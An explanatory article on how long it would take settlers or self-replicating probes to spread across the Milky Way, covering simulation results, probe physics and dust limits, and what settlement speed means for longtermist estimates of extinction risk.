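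The limit of 300 million years is rough because the calculation treats the fastest star as flying in a straight line. Stars in the disc orbit the galactic centre, and a star with an unusual speed follows a more stretched or tilted orbit instead of heading for the far side. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the galaxy's rotation, which carries the inner stars around faster than the outer ones and pulls neighbouring settlements apart.

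*The Dynamics of the Transition from Kardashev Type II to Type III* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2021) later applied the model to a whole galaxy like the Milky Way, including the stars' orbits. (A Type II civilization uses the energy of one star, and a Type III civilization uses that of an entire galaxy.) The simulation's inputs, listed by Centauri Dreams, are very cautious. The ships travel at 10 kilometres per second, about as fast as the Voyager spacecraft, and have a range of about 10 light-years, so the longest voyages take 300,000 years. Each settlement launches at most one ship every 100,000 years, and its technology survives for 100 million years. Some news reports give other figures, with ships moving at 30 kilometres per second in Universe Today's *The Center of the Milky Way is the Most Likely Place* and launches every 10,000 years in Gizmodo.

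The simulation covers a billion years, and by the end the settlers occupy the whole inner part of the galaxy. They spread slowly at first because their range is about equal to the distance between stars where they begin. The galaxy's rotation stretches the settled region into a spiral. The settlers also reach a halo star, one of the stars that orbit outside the disc, and it carries them to a distant part of the disc, where they start a second front. Settlement speeds up toward the centre, where the stars are closer together, and stalls toward the galaxy's edge. IFLScience's *Moderately Advanced Aliens Could Easily Take Over a Milky Way-like Galaxy* quotes a blog post by Jason Wright, who worked on the simulation, as saying that "the outer reaches of the Galaxy never get inhabited".

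The simulated settlers took about a billion years, roughly three times the supposed limit of 300 million, and still did not reach the rim. The slow start and the thinly scattered outer stars probably explain most of the difference. Even so, a billion years is less than a tenth of the galaxy's age, and the settlers' ships were no faster than existing spacecraft. The hard part would be keeping a ship working for 300,000 years. Wright told Gizmodo that the team was working on a version in which civilizations could become better or worse at interstellar travel.

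Settlers might also choose to stop at the centre. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, suggests that some civilizations would gather at the cores of galaxies, where stars are packed closely together and a giant black hole offers another source of energy.

### Crossing time and fill-in time

A settlement front can cross the galaxy and leave many usable stars empty behind it. The fill-in time is how long it takes to settle nearly all of them. Going from one settlement to 100 billion takes between 36 and 37 doublings, so a galaxy 10 billion years old has had enough time if each doubling takes less than about 270 million years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculate that, if every star is usable, settlers would be too slow only if their ships had a range of less than 0.07 light-years, about a sixtieth of the distance from the Sun to the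 nearest star.

Counting doublings gives only a minimum time, since settlements deep inside the settled region soon run out of empty neighbours. In the 2019 model, the settled share of a region follows an S-shaped curve, growing fast at first and more slowly as free stars become scarce. *Percolation Of 'Civilisation' In A Homogeneous Isotropic Universe* (2024) finds the same kind of growth in an idealized universe where every planet of interest is habitable. With one star in ten usable and a range of 10 light-years, a region goes from 1 percent to 99 percent settled in about 1.4 million years. This adds almost nothing to the 300 million years the front needs to cross the galaxy in that case.

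In *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Fauchez (2022) assume that settlement takes 2 billion years, though this figure is sometimes mistaken for a finding. They give half of that time to travel and half to waiting for stars to approach, then calculate how far the ships must be able to fly. Settling every red dwarf in that time requires a range of only 0.3 light-years. Settling every K-dwarf, a type of star somewhat smaller than the Sun, requires about 2 light-years, because K-dwarfs are rarer.

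The paper repeats the calculation for 2 million years, to match Hart's figure, and finds ranges of about 9 light-years for red dwarfs and 53 for K-dwarfs. These results cannot be right, because the method counts settlements without accounting for the distance between them. In the red dwarf case, 62 waves of settlement with hops of 9.2 light-years cover about 570 light-years. Even a star moving at 100 kilometres per second would add only another 670 light-years in 2 million years. The settlement front would have to move at 0.05c to cross the galaxy in that time. The problem is much less serious over 2 billion years, because the stars have time to mix.

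Haqq-Misra and Fauchez use the calculation to suggest that settlers have filled the galaxy's K-dwarfs and passed over stars like ours. K-dwarfs last 17 to 70 billion years, compared with 10 billion for the Sun, so a civilization that plans far ahead might well prefer them. But this preference would explain Hart's Fact A only if every settlement that ever came within reach of the Sun had turned it down.

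### Settlements that die out

So far, settlements in the 2019 model have lasted forever. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues then give them a limited lifetime. A settlement counts as dead when it can no longer launch ships, whether its people have died out, used up their resources or permanently lost interest. Its star is then free for others. Eventually, new settlements replace dead ones at a steady rate, and the share of usable stars with a living settlement is

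> settled share = 1 − (average pause / settlement lifetime)

If the pause is longer than the lifetime, settlements die before they can found others, and the share of usable stars that are settled falls to zero. Otherwise the galaxy stays partly settled. If 3 percent of stars are usable, ships have a range of 10 light-years, and settlements last a million years, the average pause is about 350,000 years, so roughly two-thirds of the usable stars have a settlement at any time. A usable star still has about a one in ten chance of going a million years without a settlement.

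Simulations also produced settlements where the formula predicts none. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years and the average pause was 210,000 years, so they should have died out. They survived in clusters, where several usable stars happened to be close enough together for neighbours to resettle a star whenever its settlement died, with large empty regions between the clusters. In a run with a few such clusters, a usable star had an 89 percent chance of staying empty for at least a million years. Universe Today presents this as the likelihood for our own location in the galaxy, but it applies only to the inputs of that run.

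None of this makes the crossing longer. The front may have passed the Sun billions of years ago. The model weakens Hart's step from "they have had time to get here" to "they would be here now". Hart asked why, if visitors came long ago, nobody has come and stayed since. In the model, the reason is that settlements die and the next settlers may take millions of years to come within range. A settlement that lasted 10,000 years on Earth 4 billion years ago would almost certainly have left no trace in the rocks.

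How much this helps depends on how long the Earth must have been empty. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use a million years, partly because their simulations covered no longer than that. In the example with 3 percent usable stars, the chance of staying empty for 10 million years is less than one in a million. The explanation therefore works only if traces vanish quickly or the region has very few settlements.

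It also depends on settlements being similar. In the model, they all have the same range and average lifetime. If some lasted longer or could send ships farther, they would found more new settlements, and their descendants would fill the gaps. The paper says that the fastest expanders would probably dominate a more realistic expansion. This is Hanson's selection argument again, and it is a serious problem for any explanation that relies on gaps.

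A cause that affects all settlers alike would avoid the problem. For example, Earth's own life might make the planet unusable to them, although they could still live elsewhere in the Solar System. The energy needed for interstellar travel could be another such cause. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Stephen Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 5% of the speed of light would need about six years of the entire energy output of a civilization of 900 billion people spread throughout its solar system. A ship travelling at 30 kilometres per second would need far less energy, but its passengers or machines would have to survive for 100,000 years to travel 10 light-years.

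## Fast probes and the value of the future

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask whether one civilization could send probes to every galaxy still within its reach, at half the speed of light or more, which is much faster than any ship discussed so far. Earlier work on the Fermi paradox looked mainly at the Milky Way, according to Oxford University's *Silence in the sky*. The six hours in the title are how long a civilization would need to collect the Sun's energy to power all the launches. *Eternity in six hours* also quotes Newman and Sagan's estimate that settling the Milky Way would take 50 million to a billion years, but that estimate is for slower ships.

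### Probes to other galaxies

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In the paper's plan, machines build the swarm out of the planet Mercury. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use a tenth of the power to throw material into space. Turning that material into working collectors takes five years, and the power they add speeds up the mining. Mercury is gone after 31 years, and because the growth is exponential, most of it is mined in the last four.

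Magnetic guns or lasers then launch the probes, which need fuel only for braking. Each probe carries a replicator that, like Tipler's probes, copies itself from local material. It can also build anything else the settlers need. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator weighs 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, which comes from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

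Braking accounts for nearly all of the launch mass:

> launch mass = replicator mass × e^(artanh(v/c) / u)

Here v is the speed, u is the rocket's exhaust speed as a fraction of c, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For a nuclear fission rocket, u is about 0.04. At 0.5c the exponent is 13.8, so the probe has to weigh a million times as much as its replicator, or 31 tonnes for 30 grams. At 0.8c the same rocket would need 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair the higher speeds with better rockets. The last column applies their speeds to the Milky Way:

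| Braking | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Energy collection | Time to travel 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 200,000 years |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 125,000 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 101,000 years |
| None | 0.99c | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | cannot stop |

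The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies probes can reach, because it carries the more distant ones away too fast. It also gradually slows a probe relative to the galaxies around it, so some probes could do without a rocket for braking. Probes can't slow down this way inside the Milky Way, which is not expanding.

The collection times assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 0.99c, to allow for losses to dust. With 500-tonne replicators, the collection times rise to between 750 and 11,400 years. The journeys would last up to billions of years.

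Armstrong and Sandberg also calculate that probes that left two billion years ago at 0.5c could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. If they are right, anyone who explains Hart's Fact A also has to explain why nobody came from those galaxies.

### The same speeds inside the Milky Way

The times in the last column are at least 25 times shorter than the usual range of 5 to 50 million years, partly because the probes are fast. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes also fly straight to distant stars instead of making thousands of short hops, so they need only two or three generations to reach nearly every star. Three pauses of 5,000 years add only 15,000 years to the crossing, so even at 0.1c it takes about a million years. So few generations also leave little time for the selection among settlers that Hanson describes.

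Energy would not be a serious obstacle. Launching one fusion probe to each of the Milky Way's 200 billion or so stars would take the swarm about a month. But nobody has built a launcher that can accelerate probes to half the speed of light, or a machine that can copy itself from raw asteroid rock. Nor has anyone shown that such a machine would still work after 100,000 years in space.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the design. Efficiency matters because it affects the exponent in the formula. They assume that the fission rocket extracts 90 percent of the energy available from its fuel. If it extracted only 50 percent, the probe would weigh more than 3,000 tonnes instead of 31.

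Dust is the main reason to doubt that probes could travel at these speeds inside the Milky Way, since there is much more of it within galaxies than between them. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that intergalactic probes might have to start from staging points outside our galaxy. They also assume that a coasting probe has a cross-section of one square centimetre. A 35-tonne fission probe that narrow would be about 18 kilometres long, even if it were solid uranium.

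*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) treats these limits in more detail. A grain destroys a probe if the impact releases more energy than it takes to separate the probe's atoms, which is at most about 66 megajoules per kilogram of probe. For a 2.5-microgram grain, the top speed is about 0.63c for a 1-kilogram probe and 0.91c for a 5-kilogram one. The antimatter probe in the table would therefore not survive such an impact. Heavier probes can withstand larger grains, but they need more fuel to brake.

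The size of the largest grain a probe would hit is very uncertain. Sandberg estimates that on a trip through the whole plane of the Milky Way, it would be between 7,000 and 20 million times as wide as the median grain a probe meets over the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The gas between the stars is also a problem, because at 0.87c it would hit the front of the probe with about 34 times the power of sunlight at Earth.

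Settlers could reduce the losses by travelling in stages. If only one probe in a million survived a direct flight across the galaxy, about one in four would survive a tenth of the distance. If settlers built new probes at each of ten stops, they would need only a handful per stage. Pausing for 5,000 years at each stop would add 50,000 years to the crossing. Dust may therefore rule out the longest flights without making the crossing much slower.

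Settlers can also arrive sooner by waiting for better technology. A journey of 100,000 light-years takes 75,000 years less at 0.8c than at 0.5c, so waiting makes sense if they expect to reach the higher speed within that time.

### What a delay costs

A star's energy goes unused until settlers arrive. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates the loss in potential human lives, assuming that an average star could support 10 billion people and that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10 trillion stars. On these assumptions, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives, about 600 billion of them in the Milky Way. If computers could run simulated people, the loss for the supercluster would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

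Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speeding up technology, because a delay would lose only part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last years or decades. He concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". Bostrom uses "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but many later writers use it for the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*.

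His figure is cautious, because if the galaxy stays usable for 10 billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 100 million years of delay. A 5-million-year crossing uses up at most 0.05 percent of any star's usable time, a 50-million-year crossing at most 0.5 percent, and a 300-million-year crossing, the limit set by the motion of the stars, at most 3 percent. Shortening the crossing from 50 million years to 5 million is worth at most 0.45 percentage points of extinction risk. Using 0.5c probes to shorten it further, to 200,000 years, is worth less than another 0.05 points.

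Speed matters more on other moral views. Some utilitarians care about people who exist now or will exist anyway, but not about creating more happy people. Bostrom argues that they should weigh speed against safety, because people alive today benefit from settling space only if they live to see it. This is a reason to develop life-extending technology soon, but how long settlers take to reach the far side of the galaxy matters only to people who live for millions of years.

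Speed also matters when groups race for a star, because the first to arrive gets it. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group travels 200 light-years at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. Its rival starts with fewer resources, enough for only 0.55c, but gathers more from nearby stars before launching and arrives after 214 years. To someone with no preference between the groups, the race matters only if one of them would make worse use of the stars.

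### When the risk never goes away

The comparison with extinction risk assumes that a civilization that survives its early dangers then lasts for 10 billion years. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers what happens if some risk remains. (Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the effects on the far future.) In Tarsney's main model, humanity begins to settle other stars in 1,000 years. The front moves at 0.1c and reaches the far edge of the galaxy, 130,000 light-years away, after 1.3 million years. The expected value of trying to prevent extinction is

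> expected value = p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars reached by time t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the effort raises the chance of surviving the next 1,000 years, and r is the yearly risk of an event that cancels the benefit of having survived. Such an event is usually a catastrophe, but it could also be the rise of another civilization that would have taken our place if we had died out. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t.

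If r is one in a million per year, the chance of lasting 5 million years is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent. The chance of lasting 50 million years is about 2 in 10²², so a front that needed that long to cross the galaxy would almost certainly never finish.

Tarsney's model can also show how much the crossing time matters. The table counts only the Milky Way and gives the expected value as a percentage of what it would be if settlers reached every star at once:

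| Yearly risk | 1-million-year crossing | 5-million-year crossing | 50-million-year crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 48% | 4% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 93% | 69% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 96% | 69% |

At a risk of one in a million, a 5-million-year crossing is worth almost 900 times as much as a 50-million-year one. At one in 100 million, it is worth only 1.4 times as much. The model exaggerates the difference somewhat because it spreads the stars evenly through a sphere. The real galaxy is a thin disc, so a slow front would reach a larger share of the stars early on than it would in a sphere.

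Even so, a lasting tenfold cut in the yearly risk is worth ten times as much as a tenfold faster crossing. Either change lets settlers reach the same share of the galaxy before a catastrophe, but the lower risk also makes the settled galaxy last ten times as long.

A one-time improvement in safety can matter less than a faster crossing. With a risk of one in a million and a 50-million-year crossing, a 1 percent faster front adds about 3 percent to the expected value. Cutting the risk of extinction this century by one percentage point adds only about 1 percent, if survival is likely anyway. But it is hard to see how anyone today could change the speed of a settlement front millions of years from now.

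Nobody knows what r is, and this uncertainty favours long survival. If there is even a 10 percent chance that r is one in 100 million, the chance of lasting 50 million years is at least 6 percent. Tarsney reasons the same way in comparing a million dollars spent on preventing extinction with a million spent on public health. On cautious assumptions, preventing extinction has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135. Its expected value is 47 times as high if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that humanity settles space and r is one in a million or less. Tarsney worries that the case for longtermism may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

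### Does spreading out lower the risk?

Assuming a constant risk may be too pessimistic for a civilization spread over thousands of stars. Rendall (2024) argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if they live in many places. Suppose that each settlement has a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, independently of the others, and that the average pause is 5,000 years. The formula of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues implies that new settlements would then replace dead ones fast enough to keep 99.5 percent of usable stars settled. But if there were instead a one-in-a-million chance each year that all settlements died out together, the civilization would almost certainly be gone within 50 million years.

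The disagreement is therefore about which disasters would strike everyone at once. Distance protects well against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but these are a small part of the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 10,000 from natural causes and one in six from all causes. Tarsney thinks settling space would do little, if anything, to protect against engineered diseases, nuclear war or artificial superintelligence.

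This seems too pessimistic about disease and nuclear war once settlements are light-years apart, since a voyage would last longer than most epidemics and a war around one star need not involve the others. It is much more convincing for self-copying hostile machines, because they could travel wherever settlers can. Some settlements might hide or cut off contact, but machines that visited every star would still find them.

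The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different problem in *High risk, low reward*. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, its expected future is worth only four times as much as the present century. Preventing extinction now would have enormous value only if the risk soon fell very low and stayed there. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01 percent per century, the reduction is worth 160 centuries of life at today's level, compared with only three centuries if the dangerous period lasts 20.

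Interstellar settlement would probably come too late to shorten the dangerous period. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has an 11 percent chance of surviving the 1,000 years before Tarsney's settlers set out. Thorstad's figures leave out the extra value of settling more stars, but humanity would gain that value only if it survived long enough to settle them.

Even at the lower risk of 0.01 percent per century, or about one in a million per year, a 5-million-year crossing would probably fail. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post about Thorstad's argument, objects that a constant risk of this size leads to an absurd conclusion, that survival for 10 billion years is practically impossible. The objection is reasonable if later generations can keep making themselves safer. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence that they can, because new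 technology has so far created new dangers as well.

### Living unusually early

The crossing time has little effect on another argument about the future, which holds that people today live unusually early in history. At the speed Voyager 1 is leaving the Solar System, about 0.000057c, a ship would take 2.3 billion years to reach the far edge of the galaxy. That is only about 0.002 percent of the roughly 100 trillion years that the last stars will burn. If descendants of humanity settle the galaxy and last for a large part of that time, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after us, whether the first ships leave in 100 years or in 100,000.

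Living so close to the start would be a remarkable coincidence, and some people take this as a sign that the reasoning is wrong. But saying that nobody will ever settle the galaxy would also take a lot of confidence, given how much time there is and how slow the ships could be. It is less safe to assume that the settlers would last. At a constant extinction risk of one in a million per year, they would almost certainly die out long before completing a 2.3-billion-year crossing, and people today would be early in a much shorter history.
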